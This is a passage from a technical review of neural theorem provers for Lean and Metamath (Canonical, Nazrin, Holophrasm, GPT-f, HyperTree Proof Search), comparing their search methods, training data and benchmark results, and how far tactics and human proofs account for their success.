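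Canonical decides which partial terms to pursue by multiplying together the number of alternatives it had at each filled hole and the estimated work left at each open one. It bases the estimates on results from similar holes earlier in the same search. It explores every partial term whose product is below a threshold, then raises the threshold so that each round covers about twice as many nodes as the last.

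Norman and Avigad tested Canonical on the Natural Number Game, a Lean tutorial in which beginners prove elementary facts about addition, multiplication, powers and inequalities. Canonical proved 62 of the 74 distinct statements (84 per cent). The 62 proofs took 51 seconds in total on a desktop computer, and only nine took longer than a second. Two existing Lean tactics, Duper and Aesop, proved 45 and 27 statements respectively. Most of the difference comes from induction, which neither tactic was designed for. Canonical can use induction because it receives the recursor along with the definition of the natural numbers and tries it like any other function. It has no special treatment of numbers, equality or induction.

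Canonical could not prove that a jumbled sum of eight variables equals a + b + c + d + e + f + g + h. A player does this with one call to the simplification tactic `simp`, and Duper also proved it, but the explicit term needs too many separate rewriting steps for exhaustive search. Most of the other problems Canonical failed to solve needed too many inductions.

The 84 per cent is limited evidence, because the statements are close to Lean's foundations and have fairly short terms. Norman and Avigad also selected by hand the earlier theorems that each problem required, mostly from the reference solutions, and gave them to all three programs. This helps a prover much more than access to a library, because the prover doesn't have to work out which lemmas matter. They did the same for Cantor's theorem that no function f from a set to its subsets reaches every subset. Given two lemmas, including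 one that a proposition cannot equal its own negation, Canonical took less than a second to find by itself the set that the textbook proof depends on, which contains the elements a that are not members of f(a).

Canonical also never states an intermediate claim of its own. Aryal's measurements suggest that this does not lengthen most proofs much, as long as the library's lemmas are available. In each library measured, reusing intermediate claims could halve the length of at most 2.3 per cent of proofs. Some Mathlib proofs, however, would grow by a factor of 2³⁰⁰ or more without their intermediate claims. An intermediate claim can also make a proof easier to find without making it shorter, and Norman and Avigad think that finding good ones will take a separate system that learns.

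### A finite set of tactics

*Nazrin* (Aniva, Oikawa and colleagues, 2026) keeps tactics but makes each one about as small as a single part of a term. Ordinary Lean tactics give a prover infinitely many possible moves, since `simp` accepts a list of lemmas of any length and `use` accepts any expression. Aniva and colleagues call a set of tactics atomic if it gives a prover only finitely many moves in any situation and can still prove every valid theorem.

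Their set has 20 members. Half are existing Lean tactics, some slightly restricted, such as `intro`, `apply`, `cases`, `induction` and `rfl`. The rest they wrote themselves, among them a tactic that rewrites one chosen position in a goal. The case for completeness rests on matching tactics to the parts from which Lean builds terms:

| Part of a term | Atomic tactic |
| --- | --- |
| Function | `intro` |
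| Variable or library constant | `exact`, `apply` |
| Function type, including "for all" | `pi` |
| Function applied to an argument | `tailArg` |
| Type universe, number or string | `inhabit` |
| Component of a structure | `apply`, `cases` |

A few remaining parts either cannot stand at the top of a finished term or can be converted to one of these. Aniva and colleagues conclude that the set can prove any provable statement, but they give no formal completeness theorem. The row for numbers looks the weakest, because `inhabit` takes no argument and produces some default value, so it cannot be used to produce a chosen number such as 17. They answer that another step can determine the value, for example by applying a lemma that mentions it. One could also apply the successor function 17 times to 0.

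To prove Y with `tailArg`, the prover must supply some X, a function from X to Y, and a member of X. If X and Y are propositions, this is modus ponens applied backward, and X is still unconstrained. The prover now builds X from small pieces over many steps instead of writing it in one. Each step has finitely many options, which suits a network that ranks choices, but there are still infinitely many formulas to choose from.

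To get training data, Aniva and colleagues wrote an algorithm that converts existing proof terms into sequences of atomic tactics. It succeeded on about 58 per cent of 170,180 theorems from Lean's standard library and Mathlib. The algorithm gives up after 3,000 steps or when its rules for ordering the steps fail, so its failures do not refute completeness, but they leave the claim undemonstrated for the remaining theorems.

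The prover, Nazrin, is a graph neural network, so it reads an expression as a network of linked symbols instead of as text. It is tiny by current standards, with 1.5 million parameters for the standard library and 11 million for Mathlib. Aniva and colleagues ordered the theorems so that each came after everything it depends on, then trained Nazrin on one block and tested it on the next. With 15 seconds per theorem, Nazrin proved 57 per cent of a sample from the standard library and 34 per cent from Mathlib. The test blocks seem to contain only theorems whose human proofs the algorithm could convert, which probably makes them easier than average. Nazrin also had what the paper calls perfect premise selection, so like Canonical it did not have to find the relevant lemmas.

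"Atomic" refers to how many choices a tactic offers, and an atomic tactic can still do a lot of work. `apply` performs unification, `decide` runs a human-written decision procedure for the kind of statement being proved, and Nazrin tries `intro` and the tactics that finish a goal before it uses the network. Nazrin therefore uses much less human-written proving software than an ordinary Lean prover, but a good deal more than a bare kernel.

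### Which channels stay open

Nobody seems to have published a test in 2025 or 2026 in which a language model had to write fully explicit Lean terms. *Translating Informal Proofs into Formal Proofs Using a Chain of States* (2025) notes that language models, like people, more commonly write tactics. Han and colleagues came close in 2021 when they trained their model on about a million examples of expanding a short term into a full one, but their prover used tactics. The obvious experiment would have one model attempt the same theorems three times, using tactics, short terms and explicit terms. Because the logic and library would stay fixed, the results would separate the tactics' contribution from the elaborator's.

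People can help a prover in six ways. Building explicit terms removes one of them, the help from tactics and the elaborator, but removes it completely only if the prover hasn't trained on terms that tactics produced. The logic and definitions can help more than in Metamath, because Lean's kernel computes with the definitions that people chose. The library also still helps, and Canonical and Nazrin got more help from it than Wang and Deng's Metamath prover did, because somebody had already picked out the relevant theorems for them.

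Pretraining matters as much here as elsewhere. When Han and colleagues left out the mathematical text but kept the general English text, the success rate of one version of their prover fell from 46.0 to 40.4 per cent. Canonical uses neither pretraining nor training proofs, but only because Norman and Avigad designed its search strategy by hand. Its test problems also came from a course that people had arranged in order of difficulty. A prover that also did without a hand-designed strategy would have to learn from proofs it found itself, which MINIMO attempts in a small type theory.

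## Neural provers trained on Metamath's human-written proofs

A prover can learn from its own proofs only once it has found some, and an untrained network would find hardly any in Metamath. Lample and colleagues say that if they had started from random weights, "no valid tactic would ever be sampled". Three neural provers for set.mm therefore began by imitating proofs written by volunteers. Holophrasm (2016) learned almost entirely from these proofs. GPT-f (2020) was also trained on large amounts of human text, and HyperTree Proof Search (2022) also trained for days by trying to prove theorems whose proofs its developers had withheld. Experiments with these systems show roughly how much each kind of training helped.

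### Holophrasm

*Formal Mathematical Reasoning* (2024), a position paper on AI for mathematics, names Holophrasm as the first system to show that deep neural networks can guide a search for proofs. Holophrasm works backward from the theorem. At every goal it has to settle which earlier theorem to apply, what to substitute for any unconstrained variables, and whether the resulting subgoals look provable. Whalen trained a separate network for each task:

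- The relevance network ranks theorems. It turns the goal and the available hypotheses into a list of 128 numbers, does the same for every theorem that could apply, and scores each theorem by comparing the lists.
- The generative network writes an expression for each unconstrained variable, symbol by symbol. For the goal φ → φ and modus ponens, it would have to produce something like φ → (φ → φ).
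- The payoff network estimates the probability that a goal follows from the hypotheses.

Human proofs supplied all the examples of good steps, but the payoff network also needed examples of bad ones. Whalen took the two steps that the other networks rated highest at each goal and counted the resulting subgoals as failures unless they also occurred in the human proofs. Some of those subgoals were probably provable by a route that nobody had written down, so the payoff network learned, at least in part, to recognise goals that look like the ones in human proofs rather than goals that are provable.

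The search treats the choice between steps as a bandit problem, named after slot machines. A gambler facing several machines wants to play the one that has paid best so far, but also has to try the others often enough to find out what they pay. Holophrasm builds a tree in which goals alternate with proof steps, and extends it in repeated passes that each start at the theorem:

1. At a goal, the program compares the number of steps it has tried there with the number of visits. If it has tried fewer than one step for every three visits, it adds the most probable untried step.
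2. Otherwise it follows the existing step with the highest priority.
3. At a step, it moves to the unproved subgoal with the lowest average payoff. The step needs all its subgoals, so the weakest one decides whether it can succeed.
4. Once it has added a step, the payoff network rates the new subgoals, and the program updates the averages on the way back to the theorem.

The priority of a step is

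x/n + 0.5 · v/n + √(log N / n)

where N is the number of visits to the goal, n the number of visits to the step, and x/n the step's average payoff so far. The number v measures how probable the networks considered the step, compared with the best alternative. The first term favours steps that have turned out well. The middle term favours the networks' initial preferences, which matter less as n grows, and the last term grows for steps that the search has neglected.

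Whalen gave each test theorem up to 10,000 passes or five minutes, and made several attempts that differed in how many candidate expressions the generative network kept. Holophrasm proved 388 of 2,720 theorems, or 14.3 per cent. It proved 45.1 per cent of the 457 test theorems among the library's first 5,000, which concern logic and elementary set theory, and about 8 per cent of the rest. The successful searches took a median of 17 passes, so the proofs seem to have come mostly from the networks' early suggestions.

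Tests of the separate networks point to the same difficulty as the hand proof of φ → φ. The relevance network's first choice was the theorem that the human author had used in 55.3 per cent of cases, and that theorem was among its top 20 in 87.4 per cent. The generative network reproduced all the human substitutions in only 39.1 per cent of cases with one try and 57.5 per cent with 20 candidates. Inventing expressions was therefore harder than choosing lemmas. (Both measures count any departure from the human proof as an error, even one that would have led to another proof.)

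Whalen describes Holophrasm as the first effective and complete prover that doesn't exploit hand-crafted features. A hand-crafted feature is a property of the input that a person has chosen for the program to compute, such as how often a symbol occurs in a formula. The claim is nearly true in this narrow sense, because the networks receive the symbols of a formula in order, with no indication of which properties matter mathematically. The exceptions are the four numbers that describe each symbol's place in the parse tree.

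The claim fails if "features" covers everything that people built in. Besides the filters, the length limit and the rule for finishing a proof, Whalen chose the constants in the priority formula and adapted the search from programs that play Go. The program randomly renames variables during training, which teaches the networks that the choice of letter doesn't matter. It also rejects any step that leads back to a goal it is already trying to prove. These choices are sensible, and none of them contains much mathematics. But Whalen did not test Holophrasm without them, so it is unknown how much of the 14.3 per cent depends on them.

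### GPT-f

Polu and Sutskever's GPT-f replaced the three networks with one transformer. This type of network, which is also behind today's chatbots, predicts how a text continues. Each training text consisted of a goal followed by the proof step that a human author had used for it, with the cited theorem and all the substitutions written out. The library provided about 3 million such steps from about 38,000 theorems. Given a new goal, GPT-f writes a proof step in the same format, and the checker tests whether the step applies.

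GPT-f's search is simpler than Holophrasm's. The program keeps a queue of open goals, takes the most promising one, and has the model write 32 candidate proof steps for it. It discards duplicates and invalid steps and adds the new subgoals to the queue. At first, the most promising goal is the one with the highest score, found by multiplying the probabilities the model gave to the steps that led there. If the model gave one step a probability of 0.5 and the next 0.2, the goal after both scores 0.1. Each further step lowers the score, so the program tends to explore many short partial proofs before it extends any of them far. An attempt ended after 128 rounds, and in most experiments each theorem got four attempts.

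GPT-f could generate expressions that don't appear in the goal. For example, it proved that if n and (n + 1)/2 are natural numbers, then n = 2m + 1 for some natural number m. It began with a library theorem that infers P → S from P → Q, P → R and (Q ∧ R) → S. The goal fixes P and S but leaves Q and R open. For Q, GPT-f wrote that (n − 1)/2 is a natural number, and for R, that n equals twice (n − 1)/2 plus 1. Both use (n − 1)/2, which is the required m and doesn't appear in the goal.

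Another of GPT-f's proofs shows that n − m is a natural number if m and n are integers with n at least m. Here too the model had to supply a formula, and it wrote "n − m is an integer and 0 ≤ n − m". This is one side of elnn0z, a theorem already in the library, and Polu and Sutskever say the model chose this formula because it had memorised elnn0z. Someone who saw only the finished proof might credit the model with an idea that it had taken from a human lemma.

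Polu and Sutskever then trained the model to predict whether a goal would be proved, as well as to write steps. They ran searches on the training theorems, labelled every goal that came up as proved or not proved, and trained the model on those labels. The resulting value function scores a goal by multiplying its predicted probability of being proved by those of its sibling subgoals, since a step succeeds only if all its subgoals are proved. This score replaced the earlier measure of promise in the search. They added the newly found proofs and labels to the training data, retrained the model from its pretrained state and repeated the process. Each round of searches took about 20,000 GPU-hours.

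The table gives the results for the 700-million-parameter model on about 1,000 validation theorems. Each row adds something to the one before.

| Training or search | Theorems proved |
| --- | --- |
| Formal proofs only | 31.58% |
| Pretraining on general web text | 39.61% |
| Further pretraining on WebMath | 42.56% |
| Two rounds of learning from its own searches | 47.21% |
| 32 attempts per theorem, with longer searches | 56.50% |

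The final system proved 56.22 per cent of a separate set of test theorems, which Polu and Sutskever used only once. The best earlier result, by Wang and Deng's prover, was 21.16 per cent.

The last row of the table involved no learning. Doubling the length of each search raised the score only from 47.21 to 47.29 per cent, and trying each theorem 32 times instead of four added the other nine points. Short proofs probably contribute a good deal to these percentages. *Optimising Metamath Proofs for Human Working Memory* (2026), which studies how to order proof steps for readers, finds that the median proof in set.mm has only 15 statements, although some are far longer.

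### What human text added

WebMath consisted of equal parts code from GitHub, mathematics papers from arXiv, and questions and answers from Math StackExchange. A 160-million-parameter model proved 28.96 per cent of the validation theorems without pretraining and 34.79 per cent after pretraining on WebMath. A 700-million-parameter model improved from 31.58 to 42.56 per cent, a gain of 11 points.

For the larger GPT-f model, ordinary web text accounted for 8 of the 11 points gained from pretraining, although *Formal Mathematical Reasoning* attributes GPT-f's gains to informal mathematical data. The WebMath models were trained first on a much larger amount of ordinary web text, and WebMath then added 3 points. GitHub code on its own added 2. Polu and Sutskever did not train a model on an equal extra amount of ordinary web text, so part of the 3 points may reflect longer training.

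Polu and Sutskever suspect that most of what carried over from pretraining was shallow and syntactic, but they take WebMath's advantage over code as a sign that some of it was deeper. The web text may also have contained the proofs in set.mm, since the Metamath Proof Explorer displays them all on public pages. Polu and Sutskever don't seem to have checked for this. If those pages were in the data, the model had been trained on human proofs of some test theorems in another format, and part of the apparent benefit of general text came from formal proofs.

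Increasing model size also helped more with pretraining. Going from 160 million to 700 million parameters added 2.6 points without pretraining and 7.8 points with pretraining on WebMath. A likely reason is that set.mm is too small to use a large network's full capacity, so the larger model needed other human writing as well. Even with WebMath, a model with 1.5 billion parameters did no better than the one with 700 million. Polu and Sutskever suggest that the limited number of formal proofs may be the reason.

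### Tactics as training data

Polu and Sutskever made up for Metamath's lack of tactics such as `ring` with programs that generate arithmetic and algebra proofs. They measured the programs' effect by testing models on 100 new problems of each kind. The middle column shows results for models trained on 100 generated proofs for the kind of problem being tested.

| Problem | Model | No generated proofs | 100 generated proofs | After two rounds of its own searches |
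| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9-digit addition | 160m | 13% | 78% | 90% |
| 9-digit addition | 700m | 12% | 76% | 92% |
| 9-digit division | 160m | 4% | 27% | 28% |
| 9-digit division | 700m | 5% | 32% | 47% |
| Algebraic equations | 160m | 6% | 77% | 79% |
| Algebraic equations | 700m | 7% | 82% | 88% |

The 160-million-parameter model's score on addition rose from 13 to 78 per cent after 100 worked examples. There are more than 10¹⁸ pairs of numbers of that size, so it cannot have memorised the answers and must have learned much of the procedure for adding digit by digit and carrying.

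The addition generator is effectively a tactic. Given any sum, it can write out the complete proof, and Polu and Sutskever could have let GPT-f call it during the search. Instead, they ran it in advance and trained the network on its output. The trained network failed on more than a fifth of the sums, while the generator is always right. But the network can use what it has learned when a sum comes up in the middle of another proof, without anyone having to program when to call the procedure.

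The algebra generator builds each equation by rewriting a simpler one, so it produces the proof along with the equation. Unlike `ring`, it cannot prove an equation that someone else supplies. The network starts from the complicated equation and must find a proof, which is a harder task. Its 82 per cent result therefore partly reflects an ability that the human programmers did not code, though they designed the exercises that developed it.

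So only the arithmetic generator really reintroduces a tactic as training data, but both generators move human design from the proof system into the training set. The number of generated proofs is small enough that people could write as many by hand, as Polu and Sutskever point out. The benefit extended somewhat beyond arithmetic and algebra. On ordinary set.mm theorems, the generated proofs raised the larger WebMath model's score from 40.28 to 42.56 per cent. The smaller model gained less than a percentage point, and performance fell when Polu and Sutskever increased the share of generated proofs from 1 to 5 per cent of the training data.

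### HyperTree Proof Search

Lample and colleagues at Meta kept the idea of a transformer that writes proof steps and changed both the search and the training. Their network has two roles. As the policy it proposes steps for a goal, and as the critic it estimates whether the goal is provable. The search repeats three operations:

1. Selection. Starting at the theorem, the program chooses a step, then a step for each of the resulting subgoals, and so on, until every branch ends in a goal that it has either proved or not yet examined. Together these choices form a candidate proof with some gaps.
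2. Expansion. The policy proposes steps for every gap, and the checker discards the invalid ones.
3. Back-propagation. Each gap gets the value 1 if a step has closed it, 0 if no valid step exists among those proposed, and otherwise the critic's estimate. The value of a goal higher up is the product of the values of its subgoals.

Suppose a candidate proof has three gaps. If a new step closes one of them and the critic gives the others 0.8 and 0.1, the candidate as a whole gets 1 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. The program adds this result to the running average Q of the step chosen at the theorem, and does the same further down for the parts of the candidate below each goal. In the next round it selects, at each goal, the step with the highest value of

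Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Here P is the probability the policy assigned to the step, N and n again count visits to the goal and the step, and c sets how much the search explores. Like Holophrasm's formula, this one initially favors steps the network rated highly, then gives more weight to search results as they accumulate.

Holophrasm, GPT-f and HyperTree Proof Search differ mainly in how they handle subgoals. Holophrasm follows only the subgoal that looks weakest, so it can spend a long time on that one when a sibling that looked easy is impossible to prove. GPT-f's queue can make it jump between unrelated partial proofs. HyperTree Proof Search advances all the branches of one candidate proof together, so any round might complete it.

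GPT-f's developers finished a full round of searches before retraining their model, whereas Lample and colleagues trained their network during the search. In their main Metamath experiment, 256 GPUs searched for proofs while 128 others trained the network on the results, and the search programs fetched an updated network every few minutes. The network also kept training on the human proofs throughout.

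People decided which search results the system should learn from. In smaller experiments, Lample and colleagues first had it learn from every goal that its search had visited often, a method they describe as similar to AlphaZero's. The system then proved 51.6 per cent of validation theorems in at least one of eight attempts (pass@8). When they kept only the steps of each theorem's shortest proof, it proved 68.6 per cent. On test theorems the difference was smaller, 54.4 against 57.4 per cent. Without the critic, the test score fell from 57.4 to 52.2 per cent.

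### The 82.6 per cent

The main results are as follows. Pass@32 is the share of theorems proved in at least one of 32 attempts.

| Network | Validation, pass@8 | Validation, pass@32 | Test, pass@8 | Test, pass@32 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before online training | 61.0% | 65.4% | 55.8% | 61.2% |
| After online training | 81.0% | 81.2% | 65.6% | 72.4% |

(The text of the paper gives the rise from 55.8 to 65.6 per cent as pass@32, but its results table has those figures under pass@8. The table fits the rest of the paper, which elsewhere gives 61.2 per cent as the initial test score.)

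The figure that people usually quote from this work, 82.6 per cent, counts every validation theorem that the system proved at least once during online training. Half of the statements it practised on came from the validation set. It did not see the human proofs of these theorems, but it attempted them repeatedly and trained on every proof it found. Lample and colleagues explain this, though their abstract calls the theorems "held-out". *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) credits the search method with the rise from 65.4 to 82.6 per cent, but the earlier figure already includes the new search, so the difference comes from practice. The paper also does not mention that the later figure is cumulative.

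A cumulative score is still informative, because someone with a list of unproved statements would want to know how many a prover can eventually settle, and would let it practise on the list. Repeated attempts alone do not explain the score. In a smaller experiment, a network that did not learn levelled off at 66 per cent of the validation theorems, while one that learned from its searches had passed 74 per cent after seven days with the same number of attempts.

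Online training raised test pass@32 from 61.2 to 72.4 per cent on theorems that the system had never practised on. Practice on the validation statements themselves brought a further gain, increasing the validation score's lead over the test score from about 4 points to about 9.

Lample and colleagues' prover proved 61.2 per cent of its test theorems before online training, compared with 56.2 per cent for GPT-f. This difference could easily come from how the two provers were tested, although Lample and colleagues take it as evidence for their new search. They allowed up to 10,000 expansions per attempt, while Polu and Sutskever allowed GPT-f 256 (the two groups may not count expansions in quite the same way). Polu and Sutskever also picked their test theorems at random and let GPT-f cite only earlier ones. Lample and colleagues picked theorems that no other proof in the library relies on.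 They forbade circular proofs, but seem to have let the prover cite theorems from later in the library. That could make the problems easier, while theorems that nobody cites may be harder on average than the lemmas that lead up to them.

### Human proofs, human text and self-training

Neither GPT-f nor HyperTree Proof Search was ever tested on set.mm without training on human proofs, so nobody has measured how much those proofs contributed to the results. They may account for nearly all of the systems' success, if Lample and colleagues are right that a network trained without them would never produce a valid step. Human proofs alone were enough for a GPT-f model with 160 million parameters, trained only on set.mm and without generated proofs, to prove 29.22 per cent of the validation theorems.

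The 11-point gain from pretraining in GPT-f is the clearest measurement of how much human text helps. Lample and colleagues also report large gains from pretraining but give no score for a Metamath prover without it. They got better results from arXiv papers alone than from a mixture with code, web text and Math StackExchange. Polu and Sutskever did not test arXiv papers separately, so it remains unclear whether the papers helped because of their mathematics or because of something else about the data.

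Learning from its own searches raised the score of GPT-f's larger model by 4.7 points, but little of this gain came from training on new proofs. When Polu and Sutskever retrained the model for two rounds on the proofs it had found, without a value function, its score rose only from 42.56 to 43.15 per cent. The rest of the gain came with the value function, which also learned from failures, so the model mostly became better at judging where to search. For the smaller model, the new proofs alone added 3.6 points and the value function another 2.4.

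Online training raised HyperTree Proof Search's score on test theorems by 11.2 points, the best evidence in this line of work that a prover can improve itself. But the improvement also relied heavily on human work. The training started from human proofs and kept using them, and every statement the system practised on came from set.mm, where people had judged it worth proving and had supplied the lemmas it needed. A prover that chose its own problems would have no such guarantee that they were useful or within reach. Lample and colleagues expect that searching for proofs of existing statements won't be enough in the long run, and that provers will need newly generated theorems.

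Credit for these gains can't be neatly divided among the parts of the training. Pretraining helped the larger GPT-f model almost twice as much as the smaller one, and the searches that produced new training data depended on what the model had already learned from people. The rest of the training also builds on the human proofs and the library.

### Newer models

No one seems to have published a score for a large language model from 2025 or 2026 on held-out theorems from set.mm. The later measurements are mostly reruns of the old provers. In 2024, Lin and colleagues retrained Holophrasm and GPT-f to find out whether machine-generated theorems make good training data. Before they added any such theorems, their Holophrasm proved 20.48 per cent of its test set, compared with the 14.3 per cent Whalen had reported. Changes in the set-up can evidently move a score by several points even when the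 basic design stays the same.

Other researchers have used set.mm for different purposes. *REFACTOR* (2024) trains a network to pick out parts of existing proofs that would make useful theorems. *Generating Theorems by Generating Proof Structures (Extended Version)* (2026) enumerates proofs from the axioms without a goal theorem, and uses 1,374 theorems from set.mm to judge whether the resulting theorems are worth having.

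The scores from 2020 and 2022 are therefore a poor guide to what AI can now do in Metamath. GPT-f's largest model for its final test had under 800 million parameters and the one in HyperTree Proof Search had 600 million, both far smaller than the models that now prove major open conjectures. A current model's score on the old test sets would also be unreliable, because its training data probably included the answers. According to *Psychometric-Based Evaluation for Theorem Proving with Large Language Models* (2025), the base model of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, a Lean prover, was pretrained with a focus on Lean, Isabelle and Metamath. A fair test would need theorems added to set.mm after the model's training data ended.

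## The same kind of prover with and without tactics

Scores on set.mm can't show how much the lack of tactics hinders a prover, because researchers test Lean provers on other theorems. To allow a comparison, Zheng, Han and Polu (2021) supplied 488 problems for both systems in *miniF2F*, half for validation and half for testing. They ran versions of GPT-f on the Metamath and the Lean statements. Polu had built the original GPT-f for Metamath a year earlier, and Han had led the work on co-training a Lean prover with proof terms.

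### GPT-f on the same 244 problems

The test set has 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, 60 from two American school competitions, 130 from a graded collection of competition exercises called MATH, and 34 from school and undergraduate courses. Zheng and colleagues wrote the formal statements by hand. They turned questions such as "find all x" into requests to prove that a given answer is right, which sometimes makes the problem much easier.

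Both versions of GPT-f had 700 million parameters and the same pretraining on WebMath, and each then learned from human proofs in its own system. Training took similar amounts of computation. Each search expanded up to 128 goals, and the model generated 16 candidate steps for each goal. Zheng and colleagues also ran a Lean prover with no learned part. It tried a fixed list of 17 tactics on each goal, starting with four that people had programmed for arithmetic and algebra.

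| Prover | pass@1 | pass@8 | Average steps in the proofs found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-f in Metamath | 1.3% | 1.6% | 20.3 |
| Fixed list of tactics in Lean | 18.0% | not applicable | 1.8 |
| GPT-f in Lean | 24.6% | 29.2% | 2.5 |

The validation problems gave almost the same picture, with 1.0 per cent for Metamath and 23.9 per cent for Lean at pass@1.

The 1.6 per cent solved in Metamath amounts to about four problems. The breakdown by topic lists four algebra exercises and no number theory problems from MATH. GPT-f in Lean could solve every problem that the Metamath version solved, so the version without tactics added no new solutions.

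GPT-f in Lean could also solve every problem that was solved with the fixed list of 17 tactics. Search with the list proved 44 problems and GPT-f proved about 71 in eight attempts, so roughly three-fifths of GPT-f's successes needed no learned model. Trying each tactic once on the original statement was enough for 23 problems. Expanding eight goals per problem raised the total to 44, and longer searches added nothing, so the remaining problems needed something that wasn't on the list.

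### One inequality, one tactic call

Zheng and colleagues give an example of what the model added. The problem is to show that if a and b are real numbers with a² + b² = 2, then ab ≤ 1. GPT-f's whole proof in Lean is one line:

```
nlinarith [sq_nonneg a, sq_nonneg b, sq_nonneg (a - b)]
```

The name `nlinarith` stands for nonlinear arithmetic. The bracketed expressions are hints that give the tactic the facts a² ≥ 0, b² ≥ 0 and (a − b)² ≥ 0, which are true because squares are never negative.

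The tactic argues by contradiction. It adds the opposite of the goal, here ab > 1, to the facts it already has, and multiplies pairs of facts together to get more. It then treats each product of variables as a separate unknown and looks for multiples of the facts that add up to something impossible. With x for a², y for b² and z for ab, the useful facts are:

- x + y = 2, which is the assumption
- x − 2z + y ≥ 0, which is (a − b)² ≥ 0 multiplied out
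- z > 1, which is the opposite of the goal

Substituting 2 for x + y in the middle line gives 2 − 2z ≥ 0, and doubling the last line gives 2z − 2 > 0. Adding these gives 0 > 0, so ab > 1 is impossible. The tactic finds this combination and builds a proof that Lean's kernel can check. The proof does not use the hints a² ≥ 0 and b² ≥ 0.

The model had to supply the expression a − b, which appears nowhere in the problem. Without that hint `nlinarith` fails, so the fixed list of tactics fails too. Filling an unconstrained variable in Metamath similarly requires inventing an expression that the goal doesn't determine. But in Lean, one such expression was enough for a human-programmed procedure to complete the proof.

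GPT-f found no proof of this inequality in Metamath. A Metamath prover needs the same idea, and then has to expand the square, substitute 2 for a² + b², rearrange the terms and divide by two, all by citing theorems. It also has to prove that the expressions are numbers of the right kind, because set.mm's arithmetic theorems require it.

Newer provers divide the work with `nlinarith` in a similar way. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) compares two models on a 1960 Olympiad problem that requires the bound x < 45/8. One model called `nlinarith` immediately and got an error. The other, whose training also rewarded individual tactics that Lean accepted, first proved some intermediate facts, and with these `nlinarith` succeeded.

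### Long proofs and compounding errors

Routine calculation shows the difference in proof length most clearly. Polu and Sutskever measured the average number of Metamath steps in the arithmetic proofs that their programs generated:

| Operation | 3 digits | 9 digits | 18 digits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Addition | 19 | 48 | 94 |
| Division | 13 | 93 | 292 |
| Remainder after division | 25 | 82 | 206 |
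| Exponentiation | 7 | 27 | 68 |

Systems with tactics generally need one tactic call for each of these. Polu and Sutskever estimate a smaller difference for mathematics in general, with proofs 10 to 20 times as long as their informal versions in Metamath and 1 to 3 times as long in Lean.

In the miniF2F experiment, the proofs found in Metamath had about eight times as many steps as those found in Lean. The real difference is probably larger, because the Metamath average covers only the few problems GPT-f solved there, which presumably have unusually short proofs. Zheng and colleagues print a Lean proof with three tactic calls for a competition problem about two numbers with ab = a − b. The Metamath proof of the same problem is too long for them to show in full.

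Polu and Sutskever warn that longer proofs leave more room for errors to compound. Suppose a prover gets each step right with probability 0.9, independently of the others, and can't go back. It has about a 77 per cent chance (0.9^2.5) of completing 2.5 steps, and about a 12 per cent chance (0.9^20.3) of completing 20.3. To have a 77 per cent chance of completing 20.3 steps, it would need to get each one right with probability 0.987. Even with probability 0.99 per step, it would complete the 292 steps of an 18-digit division only about once in 19 tries.

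GPT-f's search can recover from more errors than this calculation allows for, because it tries several candidates for each goal and can return to an earlier one. A single Metamath step may also be easier to get right than a Lean tactic with well-chosen hints. The calculation better fits models that write a whole proof before Lean checks any of it. When training such models, Kim and Yun treat every tactic after the first faulty one as a failure, because it continues from a state the proof never reached.

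### Other differences between the two provers

Zheng and colleagues suggest that GPT-f did much better in Lean than in Metamath mainly because it had access to high-level tactics. But the two versions also differed in other ways.

The two versions had equal search budgets only in the number of goals expanded. Each Metamath step takes up at least one expansion, so a search limited to 128 expansions can't find a proof of more than 128 steps. According to Zheng and colleagues, even simple exercises require hundreds of steps in Metamath. Even a model that never made a mistake would have failed on those. In Lean, a call to `nlinarith` counts as one candidate step no matter how much searching the tactic does internally. A larger budget might therefore have helped the Metamath version more than the Lean version. Doubling the length of searches hardly changed GPT-f's score on set.mm, but many of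 the theorems there have short proofs.

The two versions were also trained differently. The Lean version learned from proof terms alongside tactic steps, and in Han and colleagues' earlier experiment this co-training raised the score on Lean's own library from 32.2 to 48.4 per cent. As a rough guess, if co-training helped by the same proportion on miniF2F, GPT-f in Lean would have scored about 16 per cent at pass@1 without it, still 12 times the Metamath score. The Metamath version's training data included generated arithmetic and algebra proofs, but the model searched without the value function, which had added a few points on set.mm.

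The libraries may matter more. Polu and Sutskever note that set.mm concentrates on well-known theorems and has few technical lemmas of the kind that students meet as exercises. The same kind of Metamath model had proved 42.6 per cent of held-out theorems from its own library, not far below the Lean prover's 48.4 per cent on Lean's library. The two test sets may differ in difficulty, but Metamath provers evidently weren't 19 times worse at everything. They fell far behind on calculation-heavy exercises, which are very common in miniF2F. Zheng and colleagues chose problems that most systems can express, which favours algebra, number theory and inequalities over geometry and combinatorics. The four arithmetic tactics at the head of the fixed list are well suited to the first three subjects.

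The fixed list is the best evidence that tactics made a large difference, because it had no training data, pretraining or co-training to complicate the comparison. It still proved almost 14 times as many problems as GPT-f did in one attempt in Metamath. Lean's library contributed to this result, since the tactics use its lemmas. But people wrote both the tactics and the library, and the two together, without a learned model, did far better than a learned model with only a library did in Metamath. There is little doubt that tactics helped, but a fairer search budget could considerably change the size of the effect.

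### Learning from every step

Zheng and colleagues also see an advantage in having no tactics, because the model then "sees and learns on everything". From a Lean proof that ends in `ring`, a model can learn when to call `ring` but not the algebraic steps that `ring` carries out. A Metamath proof of the same statement includes each use of the commutative and distributive laws, so a model trained on it could apply them where no tactic fits. A system without tactics also yields more training examples. GPT-f had more than 20 times as many human proof steps to learn from as Han and colleagues' Lean prover.

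Aniva and colleagues, who built the prover Nazrin with its small set of atomic tactics, make a related argument about the quality of the data. Lean usually offers many tactics for the same job, and a human proof may use one of them out of habit. A model trained on such proofs can't tell whether a tactic was the right choice for the goal or just the author's preference. They also argue that counting tactics is a poor way to measure how hard a proof is, since a short proof can hide its difficulty in the long arguments it passes to a few tactics. (Metamath's authors have habits too. When set.mm states a fact in several forms, they still have to pick one.)

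Co-training with proof terms improved Han and colleagues' prover, which is good evidence that low-level detail helps a model learn. But the prover still used tactics, so a model can learn from the detail without having to write it all out in its proofs.

A prover that sees every step also has to learn every step, and GPT-f never became as reliable at nine-digit addition as a Lean tactic is. Learning addition this way may be worth the lower score if the goal is a prover that relies as little as possible on human programmers, but it is mostly wasted effort if the goal is to prove theorems.

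### Lean provers since 2021

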